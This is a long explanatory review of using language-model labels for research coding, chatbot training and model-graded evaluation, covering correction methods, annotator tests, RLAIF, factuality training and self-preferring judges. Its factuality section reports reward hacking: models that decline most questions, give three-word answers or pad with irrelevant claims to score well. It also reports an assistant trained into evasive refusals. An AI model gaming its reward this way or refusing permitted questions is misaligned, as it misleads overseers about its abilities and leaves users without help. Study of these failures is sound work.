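In the example with two parties, suppose people check a random 100 of each party's 1,000 tweets, so each tweet has a 10% chance of being checked. For simplicity, the predictions are the model's own labels, with 1 for hostile and 0 for civil. If a checked tweet was wrongly labelled hostile, its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = −9. The value is this low because it also corrects for the nine similar mistakes, on average, that nobody checked. On average, the sample contains 10 of Party A's 100 false alarms, and correcting each one lowers the total by 10, so Party A's total falls from 400 to 300. The same calculation raises Party B's total from 200 to 300, which removes the false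 difference between the parties.

The method works even if the model is badly biased, as long as every text has some chance of being checked and the researcher knows that chance. She can check more of the difficult texts if she records how much more likely she was to choose them. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, however, favouring difficult texts made little difference compared with choosing at random.

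The correction also makes the result less certain. In the example, the margin of error for the difference grows from about 4 points to 9, so a real difference of 5 points would usually go undetected. With the 200 human labels alone, the margin would be about 13 points.

Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false positives. Confidence-driven inference, a similar method that has people label the texts the model is most likely to get wrong, reduced false positives to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But both methods missed real effects more often than a simple mix of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. The simple mix detects more because it treats thousands of uncertain labels as correct, which is also why it produces so many false positives.

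Human labels alone did better on average than either correction, which is more surprising because the corrections use the same labels plus extra information. One possible reason is that the theory describes large samples. With few human labels, the first step of design-based supervised learning has little data to train on, and the researchers sometimes had to change its settings before it would produce an estimate. In their own tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found the method had little bias and reliable confidence intervals. A researcher with only 100 human labels may therefore gain little from correcting a regression, while one with a larger sample and an accurate model has more reason to try it.

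### Texts with no single right label

Both corrections move the model's result towards the human labels, even if the human labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the model marked 31% of the sample and people marked 26%. If the people had overlooked sarcasm and the model had not, the correction would make the estimate worse. If the codebook did not cover sarcasm, neither figure would be clearly right.

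For this situation, Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which give the lowest and highest results that any reasonable labelling could produce. For a percentage, the calculation is:

lowest share = clear positives ÷ all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

If 230 of 1,000 texts are clearly positive and 80 are ambiguous, the share of positive texts is between 23% and 31%. Labelling more texts would not narrow this range; only a clearer codebook could, by reducing the number of ambiguous texts.

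Researchers can find ambiguous texts without having people read the whole collection. Several models label every text, and the researcher gives each one a provisional ambiguity score based on how much the models disagree. People then judge a random sample, and the researcher uses their judgements to correct the scores, as design-based supervised learning does with labels.

Nakamura and colleagues tried this on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches. The original study examined which countries describe climate change as a security threat. Its hypothesis was that the permanent members of the Security Council would do so more than small island states. The researchers reviewed 200 random passages and found 24 ambiguous. One described climate change as "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not suggest that the Security Council should deal with it. The study's definition of a security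 threat required both.

Using the models' majority labels directly and design-based supervised learning both gave precise estimates, partly because they assumed that every passage had one right label. But different reasonable labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of the result.

However, the bounds describe an extreme case. The method finds the highest possible difference between two groups by labelling every ambiguous text from one group "yes" and every one from the other "no". A person applying one rule to both groups would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the plausible range is probably narrower. The bounds also depend on people's judgement of which texts are ambiguous. If people overlook some, the range will be too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting a text as ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible.

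### Testing a model as a replacement annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the test described earlier, which is designed to check before a project starts whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 texts. For each person in turn, it compares how closely the model and that person match the other people's labels.

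Suppose Ana is the person set aside. On 70 of 100 texts, she and the model match the others equally well. The model is closer on 12 and Ana on 18. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 82% of the texts, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 88%. Because the model costs less, it can trail Ana, but the results must show, beyond what chance could explain, that the gap is smaller than a set allowance. The model passes the whole test if this holds for at least half of the people.

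Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for a model that would replace experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because expert labels cost more. The model in the example, six points behind Ana, would win against her if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker. A model can therefore pass even if it is less accurate than every person it would replace.

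With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed on six of ten datasets. Success also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

Whether a model passes the test depends heavily on how well the human annotators do. In one of the ten datasets, crowd workers chose among 16 possible relationships between two words, and pairs of workers agreed only a third of the time. GPT-4o passed despite matching the majority label for only 38% of items. It was therefore an acceptable substitute for one of these workers, but its labels may still not have been good enough to use.

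Omar and colleagues' newer version of the test does not require the same people to label every text, which makes it easier to use with crowds. It allows the model to increase disagreement within the group by up to 10%. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the human annotators' alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass while ignoring the views of a minority of annotators.

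The results did track accuracy on a set of images for which Omar and colleagues had the correct labels. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, which a model passes if replacing a person with it leaves the group's agreement almost unchanged. A language model passed for film ratings, but the researchers could not show that it did for fact-checks of political claims. A model can also fail by making the group agree more, so the test makes more sense when researchers want to preserve the natural variety of people's opinions than when they want accurate labels.

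None of these tests measures accuracy separately for each group that a researcher plans to compare. The model in the two-party example labelled 90% of the tweets correctly, so it could easily pass against crowd workers who were right on 80%, but its labels would still show a false 20-point difference between the parties. Baumann and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to five of their tasks. On most of these, models that did better on the test tended to lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but passing did not guarantee a correct one.

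## Can model labels replace human feedback in training?

Developers have trained chatbots on model labels since 2022. In a direct comparison from 2023, people liked the results about as much as the results of training on human feedback. Accuracy studies can't settle whether models should take over this work, because people who compare a chatbot's answers check facts but also express preferences and sometimes decide how the chatbot should behave. The case for replacing people is strongest for fact-checking, but a 2026 reproduction of five methods for training models to be more factual found little improvement. Two of the models scored better on some measures because they declined most questions or answered in a few words.

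### How comparisons train a chatbot

A language model first trained on large collections of text imitates that text, including the abusive and misleading parts. Developers often correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, people rank different answers. Second, if several people ranked the same answers, the developers combine their rankings. Third, the developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Fourth, the language model writes many new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

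Developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict people's choices. For two answers, A and B, the usual formula is

chance that people prefer A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people choose A over B is 73%. If they chose B, training raises B's score relative to A's.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that the scores in the last step of training already come from a model. People therefore never see most of the answers that shape the chatbot. Human judgement enters through comparisons between answers, which typically number in the tens of thousands.

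With AI feedback, a language model also makes the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The result depends on how closely the two match and how the mismatches affect later training.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to correct the evasiveness that human feedback had caused in an earlier assistant. Crowd workers had rewarded it for evasive replies to harmful requests, and it often refused to answer controversial questions. The researchers wrote roughly ten short principles and used no human labels for harmfulness.

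In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers according to the principles and rewrote them. In one example, a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app, then revised its answer to explain that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers trained the model on the revised answers.

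In the second stage, a model received pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmfulness, but the researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both.

Crowd workers preferred the new assistant to one trained on human labels for harmfulness. However, the researchers had told these workers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who supplied the labels had rewarded evasion. The new assistant may have won partly because its training matched the new instructions.

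### Human and AI feedback compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one copy of a small model on existing human comparisons and another on a larger model's choices between the same pairs of answers. They gave the larger model each pair in both orders, because the order influenced its choice. People then chose which outputs they preferred, without knowing or needing the reference labels.

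| Judged by people | Before feedback | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. When people compared the two models directly, they chose the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The researchers estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of feedback together did no better than training on human feedback alone.

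The model's labels matched the human ones on 78% of the summary pairs, while people had agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. The comparison favours the model, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. On harmlessness, the model's labels matched people's on at most 72% of pairs, yet AI feedback produced a safer chatbot than human feedback did. Model labels can therefore be better for training even when they differ from people's on more than a quarter of pairs.

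A much smaller labelling model matched people's choices on only 63% of the summary pairs. People still preferred summaries from the model trained with its labels 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the large labeller. Random labelling errors probably cancel out in part when a reward model learns from thousands of pairs. But in another test, Lee and colleagues found that labels closer to people's produced a significantly better model.

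The researchers also tried training without a reward model. For each new answer, the labelling model gave a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the score was the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If it gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the answer scored 7.4. When both versions used the same small labeller, people preferred summaries from this version to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. This may be because a reward model learns from the chatbot's early answers and becomes less reliable as the chatbot changes.

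These results come from one family of 2023 models on short tasks. Developers have since found other uses for AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the 2026 statistical review, describes a move from preference labels to rubric-based rewards, in which a model grades answers against written criteria. The review also covers verifiable rewards, which come from an outside check such as running a program to see if it works. Where such a check exists, neither a person nor a model needs to compare the answers.

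### Facts, preferences and authority

Accuracy studies bear only on questions that have a right answer, such as "Which answer gives the correct boiling point?" They don't bear on questions about preference, such as "Which poem do you like better?", or about how the system ought to behave, such as "Should a chatbot refuse to discuss this subject?"

A model can predict which poem people will like, and researchers can check the prediction against people's own choices. Somebody therefore has to keep collecting those choices in case tastes change.

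Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority over the system. In the first role, the designers' view is the correct answer, and they can overrule any annotator who departs from it. This is close to applying a codebook, so a model may do it well. For example, Bai and colleagues ranked 438 pairs of answers and tested whether models made the same choices. The largest models did nearly as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

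High agreement between annotators is a good sign only when they are labelling facts. If the labels are meant to reflect a community's views, a representative sample of annotators should disagree as much as the community does.

An annotator with authority gives designers a reason to follow its choice even if they think the choice is mistaken. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only as a random or representative group, and that the developer probably has to consent to it. A model can't acquire this authority by being accurate, because even a perfect forecast of how a group would vote gives its members no say in the result.

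With AI feedback, whoever writes the principles has much of the power to decide. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and suggest that a larger set of stakeholders revise such principles in future. Ordinary human feedback doesn't necessarily give the public more influence, since developers still choose the annotators and write their instructions. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into questions and handling each differently. A developer might use a search-augmented evaluator to check dates and a representative panel to decide which subjects a chatbot should refuse.

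### Training on a fact-checker's verdicts

The case for replacing human feedback with model labels is strongest for factual accuracy, because evidence can settle many of the questions and checking by hand is expensive. Huang and Chen's FactAlign method uses an automated fact-checker's verdicts as training labels.

The model being trained answers questions on 38 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits each answer into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia passages. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 score is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every fact in it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce good answers and sentences and less likely to produce bad ones. The process runs three times. Each round uses new answers because the old ones become less typical of the model as it changes.

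The threshold for whole answers favours longer answers. An answer with 60 facts, all supported, scores exactly 0.75 and counts as bad, while one with 135 facts, 45 of them unsupported, scores above 0.75 and counts as good.

The results for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, fit this incentive. Its score rose from 61.7 to 86.5 out of 100, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the average number of facts per answer doubled from 67 to 135. These averages imply that unsupported facts rose from about 15 to 28 per answer. Llama 3 8B's precision rose more, from 71.9% to 78.5%, and its unsupported facts fell from about 34 to 29 per answer.

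### The 2026 reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce FactAlign and four other methods: FLAME, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. FactAlign's released model did score 2.7 points higher than its starting model, and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer. When the researchers trained a model themselves without FactAlign's general-purpose preference data, the score fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen had also found that the method needed those data.

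The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results in the same way. None of the resulting models was substantially more factual than the untrained model. FactGRPO had a small but significant gain on biographies once the researchers excluded irrelevant claims.

Some of the rewards encouraged behaviour that their designers probably did not want. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward for answering is

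2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. The released KnowRL model declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but it gave two correct answers instead of nine. Declining is sensible for a model that is nearly always wrong, but the higher accuracy did not mean that it knew more.

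FAITH was trained on short answers, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. It had the highest precision on biographies because it made hardly any claims.

FactGRPO's reward counts supported claims even if they are irrelevant. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their figures do not show that training made the problem worse. They found irrelevant supported claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that produced long answers. Excluding such claims also lowered precision less for FactGRPO than for the untrained model.

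### How unstable scores affect training

The researchers used VeriScore, the checker by Song and colleagues, to score long answers. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A list can change by one claim with little effect on the score, so this doesn't mean half the scores were wrong. But if a method uses a fixed threshold to assign training labels, a small change in a score near the threshold can reverse the label. If these changes are random, they mostly make training less efficient, since the errors tend to balance out over many answers.

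The choice of evidence is a bigger problem because its effects are systematic. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%.

The ranking also changed with the source of evidence. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia, significantly so for FactGRPO. Developers could therefore reach different conclusions about which method works, depending on which source they use. A model trained against Wikipedia alone would also lose reward for true statements that Wikipedia omits, and might learn to leave them out.

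Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In training, wrong rejections discourage the model from making true statements. They matter most for methods like FactAlign, where one rejected fact makes a whole sentence count as bad.

Even an evaluator with few errors can be unsafe to train against. Suppose it scores 99% of a chatbot's answers correctly but wrongly gives the other 1% top scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the share of wrongly scored answers can grow while the average score keeps rising. Developers need to keep checking new answers by another method, because accuracy measured before training does not cover answers the model learns to write later.

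The reproduction's shared test trained one fairly small model once with each method. FactGRPO received only about a tenth of the training used in its published version, so a full run might have done better. The study supports the claim that these scores are fragile more strongly than the claim that training for factuality cannot work.

### Search results at Microsoft

Microsoft has used model labels on a large scale for its search engine, Bing. To test and improve a search engine, developers need labels that record whether a page is useful for a given search. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) explain that hired labellers have to guess what the searcher wanted. For instance, someone who types a company's name may want its home page, but a labeller may give a high rating to a good article about the company.

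Microsoft collected ratings from people who had just made a search, and derived about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher rated one result above the other. Searchers know which result they prefer, so researchers can use their ratings to measure how accurately others predict that preference. Microsoft used the pairs to choose a model and prompt and to compare labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
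|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 1/20 |

Thomas and colleagues report that Bing had used models, together with expert labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. Bing also retrained parts of its ranking system on model labels. They say this produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in one step, but they do not give the measurements behind that figure. Microsoft also made the comparison in the table itself, using the best of several private prompts.

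People still had two important jobs. Searchers supplied the ratings used to check whether the model was right, and trained assessors relabelled a sample of its work every week. The rate at which the assessors and the model disagreed rarely changed much, and investigations found the model right as often as the assessors.

Such checks matter because small changes in wording can have large effects. On a public collection of documents, 42 paraphrases of one prompt produced chance-corrected agreement with expert labels ranging from 0.50 to 0.72. The researchers also had to build harder test sets as models improved.

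Other developers and researchers quickly adopted the approach, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which argues that the aim should be to reduce human effort rather than replace people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites evidence that models generally label relevance better than crowd workers. Rankings of search systems based on model labels also resemble those based on human labels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or higher (1 means identical rankings). However, the paper also cites work in which models missed finer differences in relevance.

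*Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a large, favourable study of UMBRELA, an open version of Bing's labeller, but warns that UMBRELA becomes unreliable when the search systems under test also use it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) demonstrates this with twelve systems that scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

### Paid experts and written criteria

With rubric-based rewards, developers need people to write grading criteria rather than compare pairs of answers. A physician might write that a good answer about chest pain must advise urgent care and ask about other symptoms. A model can then apply those criteria to thousands of answers, whereas each comparison the physician makes covers only one pair.

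News reports from 2026 describe a growing market for such specialists. In January, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported that Mercor, which recruits contractors to train AI, had hired more than 30,000 people in 2025. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. One video editor joined for up to $45 an hour. Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

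By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, which would cover little more than an hour's work at Mercor's stated average rate of $111 an hour, so high hourly rates do not imply a full-time income.

Experts often write difficult problems and mark the model's answers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September. There is less evidence that they write grading criteria. Mercor's job advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and "evaluation materials", which may include rubrics. The job is open to postgraduate students and people with two or three years' experience, so this work isn't limited to established experts.

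The pay figures vary widely and come mostly from companies that want to attract workers. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, typical advertised pay ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The adverts don't show how many people got the work or what they earned.

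General labelling has not disappeared. A researcher writing for The Conversation in August interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did routine tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day. All ten said they were getting less work as AI improved and that the remaining tasks were harder. Their accounts fit a shift towards specialised work, but ten interviews are too few to measure it. Mercor's growth does not measure it either, because a recruiter can expand without general crowd work shrinking. Its payroll also doesn't show what share of any laboratory's feedback comes from people.

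Even specialists can struggle to write problems that the models can't solve. Dagens PS reports on Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for another training company, Surge AI. He builds problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour.

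## Is evaluation circular when models grade models?

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, which can be partly circular. The judge may favour its own answers, make the same mistakes as the models it grades, or have helped to train them. Giving the judge search results reduces the problem, but it still has to interpret them, and fact-checkers of similar accuracy can give the same system very different error rates. People therefore still have to label some answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using it can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

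| Source of circularity | Effect on a ranking |
|---|---|
| The judge grades its own output | Its own model moves up, often along with related models |
| The judge and the graded models make the same mistakes | Models that resemble the judge move up, and more accurate ones can move down |
| Developers tuned a system on the judge's grades | That system moves up even if it has not improved |

### Judges that favour their own answers

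Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with summaries by other models and by people, without telling the models who wrote each one. They showed each pair in both orders because GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the order changed and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If each model preferred its own summaries 60% of the time, for example, they could not both be right. This test reveals self-preference without human labels, but it doesn't show which model is biased.

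GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at this, the models that best recognised their own summaries also favoured them most. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference but acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it.

Newer studies have found the same tendency in other kinds of work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and favoured answers from other models in its family about as much. Revealing the models' names made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar family effect among judges of text about images. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the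 judge favoured the other model's output. Excluding a judge's grades for its own answers may therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

### Self-preference or uncertainty?

A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. It will then choose its own wrong answer some of the time, even if it has no preference for its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship makes no difference.

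They reran four earlier studies this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. Uncertainty accounted for most of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 2.5 models judging answers to general requests. The middle column can be derived from the other two.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
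|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

In the Qwen test, the smallest model was guessing. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but it voted for its own worse answers about twice as often as for another model's, so a larger judge can be both more accurate and more biased. However, three other models decided by majority vote which answer was worse, so some of the "worse" answers may have been better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference across 20 models, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

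Self-preference seems to be weaker when the judge has a source to check. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in the passages for each of 275 questions, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. Each model then checked all the answers against the original passages. On average, a model caught the planted errors in its own answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

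This result is encouraging for fact-checking, but the errors came from the passages, not from the models. The study therefore doesn't show whether a judge would catch a mistake it would also make.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports on a recent test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each and used one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, to grade the papers. Astra found no violations in 11 of its own papers, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. It found at least one violation in every paper by the other six systems. Scientists agreed with Astra's verdicts on scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. Many violations were objective, such as reporting numbers that didn't match a system's own logs, so Astra may well have deserved first place. A second judge from another company would make that easier to tell.

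### Shared mistakes

A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it grades, as Kohli's test of models from seven families showed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that shared mistakes can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge model answers 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. Researchers use its answers to score two newer models, which both get those 800 right, plus some of the other 200.

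| Out of 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 850 | 950 |
| Same right answer as the judge | 800 | 800 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 150 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 95% | 85% |

Model B loses a point each time it gets a question right that the judge gets wrong, so the better model comes last. The example assumes that a better model correctly answers every question a weaker one does. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research that found this to be mostly true of real classifiers. They also used answers from Llama 3 70B to score the ten best models, as of July 2024, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which Llama itself was 79% accurate. The ranking changed considerably but did not reverse.

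High agreement with people does not rule out circularity. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test, model judges matched experts about 85% of the time. In the worst case, a judge with that record could add 15 points to one model's score and take 15 from another's, so only a gap of more than 30 points would reliably show which model is better. Leading models often differ by just a few points. Real judges' mistakes are unlikely to all favour the same model, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how far they cancel out.

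### Systems tuned to the judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers use model judges to compare systems, reward models in training and filter training data. If the same judge is used to train a system and to grade it, the system will learn to give more of the answers that the judge overrates, and the final grade will count them as improvements. This can happen even if the system and the judge are unrelated. The reference labels can also shift towards the grader's judgements, as they did in *DeepFact*, where experts revised labels in response to a fact-checker that was later scored against those labels.

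Search researchers disagree about how much circularity matters for relevance labels like Microsoft's. Supporters of model labels cite the Kendall's tau of 0.8 or higher between rankings based on model labels and those based on human labels. Critics point to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, in which an open version of Bing's labeller overrated twelve systems.

Both findings can be true, because a high tau can hide a serious mistake about one system. The measure is

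tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A ranking based on a model's labels can look reliable overall even when it puts the worst system first. Suppose the labels rank 20 systems perfectly, except that they move the worst one to first place because its developers tuned it to the labeller. Only 19 of the 190 pairs change order, so Kendall's tau is (171 − 19) ÷ 190, or 0.8.

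The supporters' evidence is therefore strongest for systems whose developers did not use the labeller. Once developers tune their systems to its labels, they need a separate test with human labels. Using a different model for the final test would help less if the two models make the same mistakes.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Researchers can correct a judge model's grades with a random sample of human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the graded model's answers, however many answers the judge grades.

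Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the model judging it is also right 90% of the time, so 100 of its verdicts are wrong. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers, in which case its 100 errors are all rejections of correct answers. Every answer it accepts is then correct, but so are half of the 200 it rejects. We can measure how often the rejections are mistaken only with human labels.

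The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, a measure of the remaining uncertainty:

without the judge: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

with the judge: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

In the second line, 0.2 is the share of answers the judge rejects. Dividing 0.09 by 0.05 gives 1.8, so 500 human labels with the judge are worth 900 without it. As both accuracies approach 100%, this ratio approaches 2.

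The saving also depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes, as the table shows for the same example.

| The judge's 100 wrong verdicts | What 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| All reject correct answers | 900 |
| Half reject correct answers and half accept wrong ones | About 620 |
| All accept wrong answers | 500 |

The judge is right 90% of the time in all three rows, but in the last row it accepts everything, so its verdicts add no information.

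The proof assumes that the human labels are correct, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased. It covers right-or-wrong grades. The researchers prove a similar limit for a common correction method when the judge gives probabilities instead. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, right-or-wrong grades reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was often well below half.

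The factor-of-two limit on label savings doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A model that can't write a difficult program might still be able to run one and see whether it works. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the theoretical limit rises to a factor of four. Halving the number of labels can also save a lot of money when experts supply them.

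Replacing the model judge with crowd workers won't avoid this limit if their majority vote is right less often than the model they are grading.

Correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, seems to need fewer human labels, but it can make a ranking worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length helped when length was unrelated to quality. On a set of summaries where people had scored longer ones higher, the correction made the judge worse at finding the best. Researchers need some trusted labels to tell whether length is related to quality in their own data.

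### Does search break the circle?

A model judge without outside evidence has to rely on what it learned in training, which may include the same mistakes as the answer it is grading. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) gives the judge a search engine. SAGE writes a query, summarises up to three results and notes what is still missing. It does this three times before deciding whether a short answer is correct.

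The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 300 ambiguous questions and grade all the answers. The table shows the share of answers that two of the judges accepted. For the reference score, GPT-4 compared each answer with a list of correct ones.

| Answers by | Reference score | GPT-3.5, no search | GPT-3.5, search | Gemini, no search | Gemini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
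| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 81% | 64% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 88% | 63% | 76% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 86% | 63% | 85% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 rated its own accuracy at 81% without search and 64% with it. The second figure is close to the 63% it scored on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Badshah and colleagues emphasise this contrast and call the first figure self-enhancement. But GPT-3.5 overrated the other two models by more (25 and 19 points, compared with 14 for itself), and without search it ranked itself last.

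Gemini's grades are better evidence of circularity. Without search, it overrated its own answers by 18 points and the other two sets by 7 and 13. Its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was only 0.26 on its own answers, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 on the others. This need not be favouritism, since a model that gives a wrong answer is likely to accept the same answer when grading it. With search, its agreement on its own answers rose to 0.67.

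Even with search, GPT-3.5's verdicts on its own short answers matched the reference verdicts only 80% of the time, so the average was accurate partly because mistakes cancelled out. On a set of real Google queries, it accepted 91% of its own answers without search and 69% with it, still above the reference score of 56%.

For long answers, a model also has to choose which claims to check. If it fails to extract a claim, as VeriFastScore sometimes did, a search can't correct an error in that claim.

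Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with people. In 32, the evidence was accurate but the judge misinterpreted it or reasoned badly. In another 13, the evidence was unclear and the judge relied on what it had learned in training, which is the circularity that search was supposed to remove.

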